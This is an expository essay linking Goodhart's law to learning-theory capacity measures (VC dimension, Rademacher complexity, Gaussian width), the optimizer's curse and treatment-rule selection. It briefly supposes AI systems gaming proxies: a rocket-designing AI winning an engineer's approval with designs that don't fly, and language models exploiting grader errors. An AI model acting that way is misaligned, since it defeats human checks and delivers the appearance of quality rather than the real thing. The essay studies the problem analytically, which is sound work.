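# Hypothesis-class capacity as a measure of optimization power in Goodhart arguments

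## The question, and how learning theory measures the size of a search

Goodhart's law holds that when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the name to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". A school whose funding depends on test results drills its pupils in test questions, and a language model that developers train against an automatic grader can drift toward whatever the grader overrates. In both cases someone optimizes a proxy, a score that stands in for the true value, meaning what they actually want. People who work on AI safety worry about this because modern AI systems are produced by very heavy selection for high scores. They expect the damage to grow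 with the strength of the selection, which they call optimization power, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

Scott Garrabrant, one of that paper's two authors, has asked how to measure the amount of optimization in a search. Like many of his colleagues, he talks of "n bits of optimization", and he pictures drawing 2ⁿ options at random and keeping the one that scores best. Ten bits is the best of 1,024, and twenty bits is the best of about a million. But engineers seldom search like that. They mostly use gradient descent, which starts at some point and moves step by step in whichever direction improves the score fastest. Garrabrant wanted to know whether random sampling models gradient descent well enough and, if it doesn't, what measure should replace it.

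Suppose an AI system designs rockets to a written specification, and a human engineer looks through the designs until one seems acceptable. The engineer's approval is then an independent check on the specification. Now suppose the system optimizes for both the specification and an accurate model of the engineer's approval. Garrabrant worried that it might find designs that win approval but don't fly, which would make the check useless. His hunch was that approval remains a useful guide when the designs come from random sampling, even a great deal of it, but not when they come from local search.

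The unit itself is older. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) scores the outcome a process reaches by dividing the number of possible outcomes by the number that rank at least as high, then taking the base-two logarithm. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as two bits, because it is in the top quarter. A solution that would take a million random tries to match counts as 19.9 bits. This roughly fits the sampling picture, since the best of 2ⁿ random draws usually falls around the top 1/2ⁿ of the range.

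Yudkowsky grants that nobody could calculate the number of bits for most real problems. *How to measure optimisation power* also objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is, so a solution could require ten thousand extra bits and be only slightly better. Goodhart's law raises a further problem. If the ranking comes from the proxy, the number of bits measures how far up the proxy's scale the search climbed, but not how the true value changed.

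Garrabrant proposed an experiment to test whether the way a search reaches a given proxy score affects the true value it finds, and two researchers who had attended a workshop with him ran a version of it. They used a small neural network as the true value and trained a second network, the proxy, to imitate it from only 50 sampled points. They drew a million random points, moved those same points uphill on the proxy with 50 steps of gradient search, and compared the two groups at equal proxy scores. The points from gradient search had lower true values. When they instead trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true function rather than its heights, the result reversed. This was a toy experiment, averaged over ten runs, and it supports few conclusions about gradient descent in general. But it does show that two searches can reach the same proxy score with different true values, and that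 which search does better depends on how the proxy is wrong.

### Overfitting as a Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in that score. They regard this kind as unavoidable, since any inexact measure has some error to select for. In the extremal kind, selection leads to unusual conditions where the usual relation between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. In the causal kind, intervening on the proxy breaks its connection to the true value. In the adversarial kind, other agents with their own goals cause the failure.

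Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, argues that the familiar problem of overfitting is Goodhart's law under another name. A programmer wants a model that performs well on new data but can train it only on data already collected. The training score is the proxy, and performance on new data is the true value. At first both improve, because they have a lot in common. Once the model has exploited what they have in common, the training score keeps rising while performance on new data stalls and often gets worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's score on a sample, its score over the whole population, and the goal its makers had in mind, and argues that the same Goodhart reasoning applies to the discrepancy between any two of these.

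The comparison is useful because there is already a theory of overfitting. Since the 1960s, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how far a score on a sample can mislead someone who picks the top scorer. The answer depends on how wide a range of options that person was choosing from. A measure of that range seems close to what Garrabrant was asking for.

### The proxy gap and the regret

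Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the option class, the set of everything the search may choose from, which learning theorists call a hypothesis class. Its members could be classifiers, medical treatment rules, policies (rules for what to do in each situation) or whole plans. Each option $f$ has a true value $V(f)$ and a proxy score $U(f)$. In the overfitting case, $V(f)$ is the option's average score over the whole population and $U(f)$ is its average score over $n$ cases drawn independently from that population. Textbooks usually minimize errors instead of maximizing scores, which only flips some signs.

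The proxy gap of an option $f$ is $U(f) - V(f)$, which is positive when the proxy overrates the option. The search picks $\hat f$, the option with the highest proxy score, and $f^*$ is the option with the highest true value. The regret, $V(f^*) - V(\hat f)$, is the true value the chooser gives up by trusting the proxy.

Loose discussions of Goodhart's law often confuse gap with regret. If a proxy adds ten points to every option's true value, every option has a gap of ten, but the regret is zero because the ranking is still right. Wahi (2026) makes this point with a reward that is off by a constant in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a comparison of ways to optimize language models. If a proxy instead correctly scores the winner at 60 but scores another option at 50 when it is really worth 90, the chosen option's gap is zero and the regret is 30.

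For a single option fixed in advance, the gap between the sample average and the true average is not a serious problem. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says the probability that the two averages differ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. But von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory* that this guarantee covers only an option chosen independently of the data, and a search uses the data to choose its winner.

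Their example of what can go wrong is a pure memorizer. Cases are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right label is −1 below one half and +1 above. The memorizer stores the labels of the cases in the sample and answers +1 to everything else. It is right every time on the sample but only half the time on new cases. Its proxy score is therefore 1 and its true value is ½, and collecting more data does not narrow the gap of ½ between them.

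The way out starts from a step that looks too simple to be of any use. Whatever option the search picks, it is a member of the class, so its gap is no larger than the largest gap in the class:

$$U(\hat f) - V(\hat f) \;\le\; \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,[\,U(f)-V(f)\,].$$

(The symbol "sup" means the maximum, give or take a technicality.) The left side depends on which option won, but the right side depends only on the class and the sample, so mathematicians can analyze it without knowing how anyone searched. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) uses the same step to explain why the ordinary law of large numbers, which deals with one option at a time, is not enough. The argument needs uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, the estimated scores of all the options in the class are close to their true averages simultaneously.

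Uniform convergence also takes care of the regret. Split it into three pieces:

$$V(f^*) - V(\hat f) = [V(f^*) - U(f^*)] + [U(f^*) - U(\hat f)] + [U(\hat f) - V(\hat f)].$$

The middle piece cannot be positive, because $\hat f$ has the highest proxy score. If every option's proxy score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, each of the outer pieces is at most $\varepsilon$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. The chosen option's score can be up to $\varepsilon$ too high, and the best option's score can be up to $\varepsilon$ too low.

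The same line also shows that regret is at most the winner's gap minus the gap of the truly best option. When the proxy is an unbiased sample average, the best option's gap is zero on average, because which option is best doesn't depend on the sample. Expected regret is therefore at most the winner's expected gap. But a positive expected gap doesn't imply regret. If all the options are equally good, picking the top scorer produces a positive gap on average and no regret.

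### How wide is the class?

All of this moves the question to the size of the largest gap in the class. The simplest case is a class with a finite number $m$ of options. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is no more than the sum of the chances for each one, so it is at most $2m\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Solving for $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every option in the class has a score within

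$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. The number of options enters only through its logarithm. With 1,000 sampled cases and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points for a single option, 9.4 for a million options and 12.5 for a trillion.

Someone who draws $2^k$ options at random, before looking at the data, and then keeps the top scorer has searched a class of size $2^k$. The logarithm of that size is $k$ bits, and the margin grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$, no matter how large a space the options came from. So for this kind of search, Garrabrant's bits of optimization are already a measure of capacity, the general name for any measure of how rich an option class is. Gradient descent, by contrast, uses the data to decide where to go next, and nobody can list beforehand the few options it might end up with, so the safe course is to count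 everything it could reach.

The set of options a search could reach is usually infinite, so counting the options doesn't help measure its size. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different patterns of answers the options can give on the sample. For example, one class contains every rule that answers yes to numbers below some threshold and no to numbers above it. There are infinitely many such rules, but on 1,000 distinct points they produce only 1,001 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the class is quite small by this measure.

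VC dimension turns this into a single number. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points no and the right one yes, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that label points yes inside an interval and no outside it have VC dimension 2, since they cannot label the outer two of three points yes and the middle one no. Linear rules in $p$ variables, which compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, have VC dimension $p+1$. For functions with numerical outputs, the counterpart is the pseudo-dimension, which is also $p+1$ for linear regression on $p$ variables with an intercept.

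The VC dimension need not equal the number of adjustable quantities in the rule, although it does in these examples. A family of rules built on a sine wave, with the frequency as its one adjustable number, has infinite VC dimension, because a wave with a high enough frequency can fit any labels on suitably placed points. A finite class of $m$ options has VC dimension at most $\log_2 m$, but it can be far lower. For example, a class of a million thresholds has VC dimension 1, although $\log_2 m$ is about 19.9 bits.

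Once the sample is larger than the VC dimension $d$, the number of patterns a class can produce grows only like $n^d$ and no longer doubles with each new point. Substituting that number for $m$ in the finite formula and tightening the argument gives a largest gap in the class of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a constant and a term for the confidence level. A linear rule on nine variables has $d = 10$, so with 1,000 cases $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1. Halving that takes four times the data. A class of yes/no rules has uniform convergence, whatever the source of the data, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

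VC dimension takes no account of the data that actually turn up, and so it prepares for the worst. Rademacher complexity does take account of them. It measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Take the sample, toss a coin for each case to get a random sign $\sigma_i$ of plus or minus one, and find the option whose scores line up best with those signs. The average quality of that fit is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, s_f(z_i)\right],$$

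where $s_f(z_i)$ is the score of option $f$ on case $z_i$. A class with a single option gets zero, since a fixed list of scores has no tendency to agree with coin tosses. A class that can produce any pattern of scores between −1 and +1 gets 1. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) states the intuition plainly: if a class cannot fit random noise well, then there is a limit to how far its sample averages can stray from the population averages.

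The proof goes by way of a second sample that nobody ever collects, a "ghost sample". An option's true value is its expected average on the ghost sample, so the expected largest gap is no bigger than the expected largest difference between an option's averages on the two samples. Both samples come from the same source. Swapping a case in one for its partner in the other therefore changes nothing on average, and a coin toss may as well decide each swap, which is where the random signs come in. Separate the two samples again and each contributes one Rademacher complexity. Together with the simple step from earlier, this gives the central inequality:

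$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(\hat f)-V(\hat f)\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}[\,U(f)-V(f)\,] \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal{F}).$$

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the right-hand inequality in one line, for errors instead of scores, and adds that a closely related lower bound exists. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) likewise describes Rademacher complexity as tightly controlling uniform convergence, from above and from below. Rademacher complexity therefore closely tracks the largest gap in a class. The looseness in the overall bound, which can be large, comes from the left-hand inequality.

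### From the class to the search

The memorizer shows how loose that step can be. If the class contains every possible yes/no rule on the numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule is scored by its accuracy, the Rademacher complexity is ½ and the central inequality allows a gap of up to 1, which is no constraint at all. At least three kinds of rule in this class get a perfect score on the sample: the correct rule, with a gap of 0; the memorizer, with a gap of ½; and a perverse rule that gets every case outside the sample wrong, with a gap of 1. The class has the same capacity whichever of them a search returns. Capacity reflects the worst rule in the class, here the perverse one, which a practical search may never find.

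Wahi defines the largest proxy gap available in a class of language-model policies and calls it a capacity measure, but warns that it does not predict what a particular optimizer will find. He distinguishes it from the gap that a proxy optimizer actually encounters and from the largest fall in true reward during a run. If one class contains another, its largest gap is at least as big as the other's. But searching the larger class does not necessarily turn up worse exploits for the same amount of computing, because a search of a large class can miss something that a more structured method finds quickly.

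*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that capacity belongs to the class, not to the options inside it. A class of three very intricate rules has small capacity, and a single intricate plan, taken alone, has none. A class with VC dimension zero contains only one rule, so there is nothing to search. The paper also discusses how VC dimension depends on what counts as one data point. If one redescribes a problem so that every two observations count as one, the VC dimension and the number of data points both go down, and the bound keeps its meaning only if both change together. This matters little for classifiers, but with policies that act over many steps, somebody has to decide whether a data point is a step or a whole run.

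There are four tests for whether a measure of capacity can also serve as a measure of optimization power. The same tests apply whether someone is picking among noisy options or training a language model. They also apply to rival measures such as bits or KL divergence, which measures how far a search has moved a probability distribution from its starting point.

VC dimension is known exactly for simple classes but only roughly for complicated ones. Computing Rademacher complexity requires finding the best possible fit to random signs, which is computationally intractable in general for neural networks, so a practical search gives only a lower estimate.

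A useful measure of capacity should at least rise and fall with the observed gap between performance on training data and performance on new data. An upper bound on that gap can be true but too loose to predict its size. For ordinary neural networks, the VC dimension is so large that the resulting bound allows any gap, so it can't explain how well they do on new data.

Garrabrant's original question was about comparing different search methods. Random sampling and gradient descent can search the same class with the same proxy and select different options, but a capacity measure that depends only on the class has the same value for both.

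In everything derived above, the proxy is a sample average of the true value, so the gap between them is sampling error and shrinks with more data. The question is whether the result still holds when the proxy is misspecified, meaning that it would differ from the true value even with unlimited data. For example, planners who want useful nails might reward a factory for the number of nails it makes. They can count every nail correctly and still end up with a warehouse of tiny ones.

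## Picking the best of many noisy options

The simplest kind of search has no steps. Someone has $N$ options, gets one imperfect score for each and keeps the option with the highest score. Funders do this when they rank grant proposals by referees' marks, and so do engineers who sample many answers from a language model and keep the top-rated one. Suppose the score of option $i$ is

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

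where $V_i$ is its true value and the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. An option's proxy gap is then just its error, so the winner's gap can be no larger than the largest of the $N$ errors.

A short calculation limits the average size of that largest error, $M$. For any positive number $s$, $e^{sM}$ is one of the terms in the sum of all the $e^{s\varepsilon_i}$, so it is no bigger than the sum. Each term averages $e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$, a standard fact about normal errors. Because the exponential curve bends upward, $e^{s\,\mathbb{E}[M]}$ is at most the average of $e^{sM}$. Together,

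$$e^{s\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[e^{sM}] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[e^{s\varepsilon_i}] \;=\; N e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \ln N/s + s\sigma^2/2$. This is true for every $s$, so one may as well pick the $s$ that makes the right side smallest, which is $\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

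The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) give the same proof and point out that it never uses independence. The proof also works for any errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If each score is an average over $n$ sampled cases, each scored between 0 and 1, then $\sigma$ can be taken as $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ and the bound becomes $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$. This is the learning theory margin for a finite class, without the term for the confidence level.

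The exact average has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by numerical integration. In units of $\sigma$:

| Options | Bits ($\log_2 N$) | Average largest error | Bound $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 100,000,000 | 26.6 | 5.71 | 6.07 |

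Squaring the number of options doubles its logarithm, so it raises the bound by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The exact average largest error grows a little faster, by a factor of 1.5 from a thousand options to a million. The returns still diminish quickly. The first bit of selection, from one option to two, adds $0.56\sigma$ to the average largest error, while the twentieth, from about half a million options to a million, adds about $0.14\sigma$.

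DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, call $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ a poor approximation and urge statisticians to stop using it as one unless $N$ is extremely large. That is fair if someone needs the number itself, but the bound works rather well for judging how a wider search affects the gap. It rises along with the true figure, and it is 40 percent too high at ten options and 8 percent too high at a million, much closer than most capacity bounds come.

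### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They considered an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives, each without bias, and a client who takes the one with the highest estimate. In their first example (reproduced in Ben-Haim, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019), three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the client should expect to be disappointed by that much. With four alternatives the expected disappointment is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

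This disappointment comes with no regret, because all the alternatives were equally good. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says that the optimizer overestimates how well its decisions will turn out, but the decisions themselves aren't bad. In his example, a planner who takes the best-looking branch at each choice in a decision tree, and then averages those branches' estimated payoffs, will overestimate the value of the whole tree.

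Smith and Winkler also tried true values of $-\Delta$, $0$ and $+\Delta$. As $\Delta$ grows, the best alternative stands out more clearly and the disappointment shrinks. Their original figures for this case contained a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. At $\Delta = 0$ the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is zero. At $\Delta = 1$ the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, and the client picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time. The average regret, calculated from how often the client picks each of the other two, is then about 0.3. By $\Delta = 3$ both the disappointment and the regret are below 0.1. There are three options throughout and the noise stays the same, so a measure built only from the number of options and the noise can set an upper limit on the disappointment and the regret here but can't track how either changes.

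### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI and called it "Goodhart's curse". The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* considers developers who try to teach an AI system what people value but end up with a learned score $U$ that only estimates the true value $V$. Even if $U$ is right on average, a system that looks for the highest $U$ will tend to choose an option where $U$ overestimates $V$. A more capable system in effect searches a larger space, so it should find bigger errors.

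More learning brings the system's estimate closer to the target its developers specified, but it doesn't correct mistakes in that target. The normal-noise calculation treats both estimation error and specification error as random, with a known spread. That assumption is reasonable for estimation error but much harder to justify for specification error.

The article also has an example in which the curse does cause bad decisions. Five actions are worth \$10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of \$2. Another five are worth −\$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of \$100. On average, the highest estimate is about \$12 among the good actions and about \$96 among the bad ones. The search picks a bad action roughly nine times in ten, and each time it ends up \$30 worse off than with a good one. Selecting for high scores also selects for options that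 are hard to score, and the number of options doesn't measure this effect.

### A million near-copies

A count of options is also easy to inflate. An engineer could produce a million versions of one rocket design that differ only in paint shade. If a simulator overrates the design, it overrates every version by almost the same amount, so choosing the best of the million involves hardly any selection.

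Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives, each of which an analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate by the same fixed amount. The client picks the one with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high and the client therefore picks an overrated alternative. Averaged over all cases, the chosen estimate is too high by half the fixed amount. If the two errors are always the same, the chance of picking an overrated alternative is 50 percent and the average overstatement is zero.

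Suppose the errors are normal and any two have correlation $\rho$. Each error is then the sum of a part that all the options share, which doesn't affect which one wins, and an independent part with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Only the independent part contributes to the average largest error, so that average is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the figure in the table. A million options with a correlation of 0.9 give $1.54\sigma$, the same as ten independent options. At a correlation of 0.99 they give $0.49\sigma$, less than two independent options would. The bound of $5.26\sigma$ still holds in both cases but is no longer informative.

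Counting does work for options that are far apart. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) includes a result called Sudakov minoration, which says that if the difference between any two of $N$ options' errors has a standard deviation of at least $a$, the average largest error is at least a constant times $a\sqrt{\ln N}$. So one could remove options from a class until no two are close together, then count the rest. This is also why some infinite classes are manageable. Infinitely many independent normal errors have no finite maximum, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* notes, but in most statistical problems the options' errors depend on one another enough to keep the maximum finite.

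A measure called Gaussian width avoids counting altogether. Describe each option by a list of numbers $a = (a_1, \dots, a_p)$ that gives how strongly each of $p$ independent sources of noise affects its score. The width of a set $A$ of such lists, as *Structured Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2016) defines it, is

$$w(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{a\in A}\, \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j g_j\right],$$

where the $g_j$ are independent standard normal draws. If the errors really are normal, this is the average largest error itself and not merely a bound on it. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, every option has a weight of about $0.995\sigma$ on a shared source and $0.1\sigma$ on a source of its own. The shared source averages out to nothing and the width is $0.49\sigma$. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) uses Gaussian width for the same reason, in problems where a decision-maker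 faces a very large number of related actions.

Rademacher complexity is a closely related measure that uses coin tosses instead of normal draws and takes each option's list of numbers from its scores on the actual sample. Near-copies get similar scores on each case, so adding them barely increases the complexity.

With a million threshold rules and a sample of 100 cases, where a rule scores +1 for answering yes and −1 for answering no, putting the number of rules into the bound gives $\sqrt{2\ln 10^6/100}$, or 0.53. The rules can produce only 101 different patterns of answers on 100 cases, and counting patterns instead lowers the bound to 0.30. The Rademacher complexity itself is 0.15, because most of those patterns are also close to one another. Replacing the coin tosses with normal draws gives almost exactly the same number. The central inequality limits the winner's average gap to twice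 the Rademacher complexity, which is about 0.3 here, whereas using the bound from the number of rules would give a limit of just over 1.

The correction depends on knowing how the options' errors are related. When scores are sample averages, the sample contains that information, since two options that do well and badly on the same cases must have similar errors. When the score is one engineer's approval of each design, there is no such record, so someone has to guess which designs the engineer would misjudge in the same way.

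### Why the top scorer can still be the best bet

In a reply to Garrabrant's question, John Maxwell objected that none of this shows a wide search is harmful. He argued that if the proxy is the true value plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, it is still worth maximizing the proxy as hard as possible, because the options with the highest proxy values will tend to have both a large positive error and a high true value.

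The argument is easy to check when the true values are themselves normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. For an option with score $u$, the expected true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(u-\mu).$$

A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's excess score is therefore real and the rest is error. The share doesn't depend on how many options there were. If the true values and the errors are equally spread out, half of the excess is real, whether the winner beat nine rivals or a million. With $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the averages are:

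| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap | Best true value available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

Every column rises. Someone who stopped at ten options because the gap was growing would end up with a true value of 1.09 instead of 3.44. Even the regret is a poor warning sign here, since it grows only because the best available option improves faster than the chosen one.

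The formula also gives a way to correct for the curse. Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate with "disciplined skepticism", which means moving it toward what one would have expected beforehand. If every option is equally noisy, this changes the client's expectations but not the choice, because the ranking stays the same. The choice can change too when some options are noisier than others. In Arbital's example, the ten true values have a mean of −\$5 and a standard deviation of \$15. Someone who knew this and the noise levels would lower the bad action's estimate from \$96 to about −\$3 and leave the good action's estimate of \$12 almost unchanged.

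Somebody has to supply those figures, and Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from. Arbital's article warns that a very wide search would also select for any mistakes in them. No single correction is best for every purpose. For randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes regret from two versions of the winner's overstatement and finds that the right method depends on which of these the decision-maker wants to reduce.

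According to Arbital's article, Garrabrant had himself noticed that selection works well in the normal case, and nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for the curse to apply. Maxwell added his own condition that the noise must be about the same size everywhere. A learned model's errors are likely to be larger on inputs unlike its training data, so a hard search may pick such inputs mainly for their errors.

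### When harder selection stops paying

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas partly worked out what happens to the average true value as one selects for higher and higher scores, still assuming that the error is independent of the true value. The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as a normal tail is, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value eventually falls back to what it would be without selection.

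A high score can come from a large error, a large true value, or a mix of the two, and high scorers mostly arise in whichever way is least improbable. Suppose the score has to reach 6. If errors and true values are both standard normal, the improbability of a value $x$ grows like $x^2/2$ on a logarithmic scale. An even split of 3 and 3 then has an improbability of $4.5 + 4.5 = 9$, compared with 18 for getting all 6 from one source, so high scorers tend to have a good deal of both. If improbability grows only like $\sqrt{x}$, the split comes to about 3.5 and the single source to about 2.4, so each high score tends to be almost all error or almost all true value. If improbability grows even slightly more slowly for errors than for true values, error accounts for most of the high scores as the required score rises.

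Kwa and Thomas call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". Readers pointed out that the name is a little strong, because the result is only as bad as choosing at random. Kwa and Thomas replied that for a developer who trains a model to be safer, getting back the untrained model's behavior would be bad enough.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options in the same setup. With normal errors, the correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly. With exponential errors and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it reaches zero and the average true value levels off. With power-law errors, which have much heavier tails, the correlation turns negative, and the average true value rises at first and then drops sharply.

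For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the proxy and the true value have correlation $r$ over all the options, the fraction kept should be no smaller than $\sqrt{1/r^2-1}$. At a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14 percent. Keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is far from universal. In one of their own examples, where true values also follow a power law, the formula gives a limit of 8 bits of selection, but the harm begins only at around 22 bits, which is roughly the best of four million. If the true values have the heavier tail, the proxy becomes a better guide the harder one selects.

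The gap also stops tracking the logarithm of $N$ when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the probability density of an error $x$ falls off as $x^{-3.5}$, which still gives it a finite standard deviation. The largest of a million such errors averages about 250 standard deviations, compared with 4.86 for normal errors. Predicting the gap therefore requires knowing the error distribution as well as $N$. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees light tails for the sampling error in averages of bounded scores, but errors from other sources can still have heavy tails.

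El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an error of that sort. In their simulation, a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable number chooses content for a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The proxy is the user's satisfaction as computed by a model that underestimates the drift. Over 100,000 random settings, the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the highest true value available was 56,539. They don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but in it a search of under 17 bits lost about 98% of the available true value, using a proxy that most people would have called good.

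The error in that simulation isn't independent of the true value, and errors in real proxies probably aren't either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For true values and errors that are jointly normal with covariance $c$, they find that the real share of a high score approaches

$$\frac{\tau^2 + c}{\tau^2+\sigma^2+2c},$$

which is the earlier formula when $c$ is zero. The share is positive whenever the true values vary more than the errors do, which is the case they call benign. It can be negative otherwise. With $\tau^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value. But the numerator is also the covariance between the true value and the proxy, so this happens only if the proxy pointed the wrong way from the start.

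The broader claim in their abstract, that dependence makes no difference to the kind of Goodhart effect when both tails are light, is too broad. Suppose true values are standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all the others. Both tails are light, and the proxy equals the true value for the best options. Yet the highest scores nearly all belong to mediocre options with large errors, and the winner's average true value never gets far past 1, however many options there are. If the error had the same spread for every option, that average would rise indefinitely as the number of options grew.

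When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the true value, stronger selection can lower the average true value of the selected options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but heavier tails where the true value is lower. As selection increases, the average true value falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where true values cannot go below zero, the average falls to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Both results depend on which options have the large errors.

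## Choosing a treatment rule from trial data

A job-training program helps some applicants more than others, and an agency may want to offer it only to those likely to benefit. Suppose the agency has already run a randomized trial of the program. For each person, it knows a few characteristics (such as education and past earnings), whether they were offered training, and what they later earned. It can then compare many rules for offering training and adopt the one that would have done best in the trial. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, call this method empirical welfare maximization. Each rule is a very simple policy, since it makes a single yes-or-no decision about each person.

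The true value $V(f)$ of a rule $f$ is the average outcome if the agency applied it to the whole population. The trial doesn't show this directly, because the rule would have treated some people differently from the way chance treated them. The remedy is to count only the people whose treatment in the trial agrees with the rule, and to divide each outcome by the probability of that treatment. If two-thirds of the applicants got an offer, someone with an offer who earned \$12,000 counts as \$18,000, and someone without one who earned the same counts as \$36,000. A person the rule would train has a two-thirds chance of entering the sum, at one and a half times their earnings, so on average the sum contains what that person would earn with an offer. The proxy score is

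$$U(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{D_iY_i}{e(X_i)}\,f(X_i) + \frac{(1-D_i)Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}\,\bigl(1-f(X_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $X_i$ stands for the person's characteristics, $Y_i$ for the outcome and $e(X_i)$ for the probability of an offer. $D_i$ is 1 if the person got an offer in the trial, and $f(X_i)$ is 1 if the rule would make one. For any rule fixed in advance, this score is right on average.

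Collecting the terms that depend on the rule turns the score into a constant plus the average of $g_i f(X_i)$, where

$$g_i = \frac{D_iY_i}{e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-D_i)Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}.$$

The rule that scores best treats people with positive $g_i$ and does not treat people with negative $g_i$, as far as the class allows, with each mistake weighted by $|g_i|$. Finding this rule is the same problem as fitting a classifier with weighted errors, except that we never observe the correct label for any individual, because we see only one of each person's two possible outcomes.

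The weights don't increase the capacity of the class either. Tetenov (2017), in the lecture slides *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, gives a lemma that the pseudo-dimension of the weighted scores is at most the VC dimension of the rules (the largest number of points they can label in every possible way). Uniform convergence therefore holds for treatment rules as it does for classifiers.

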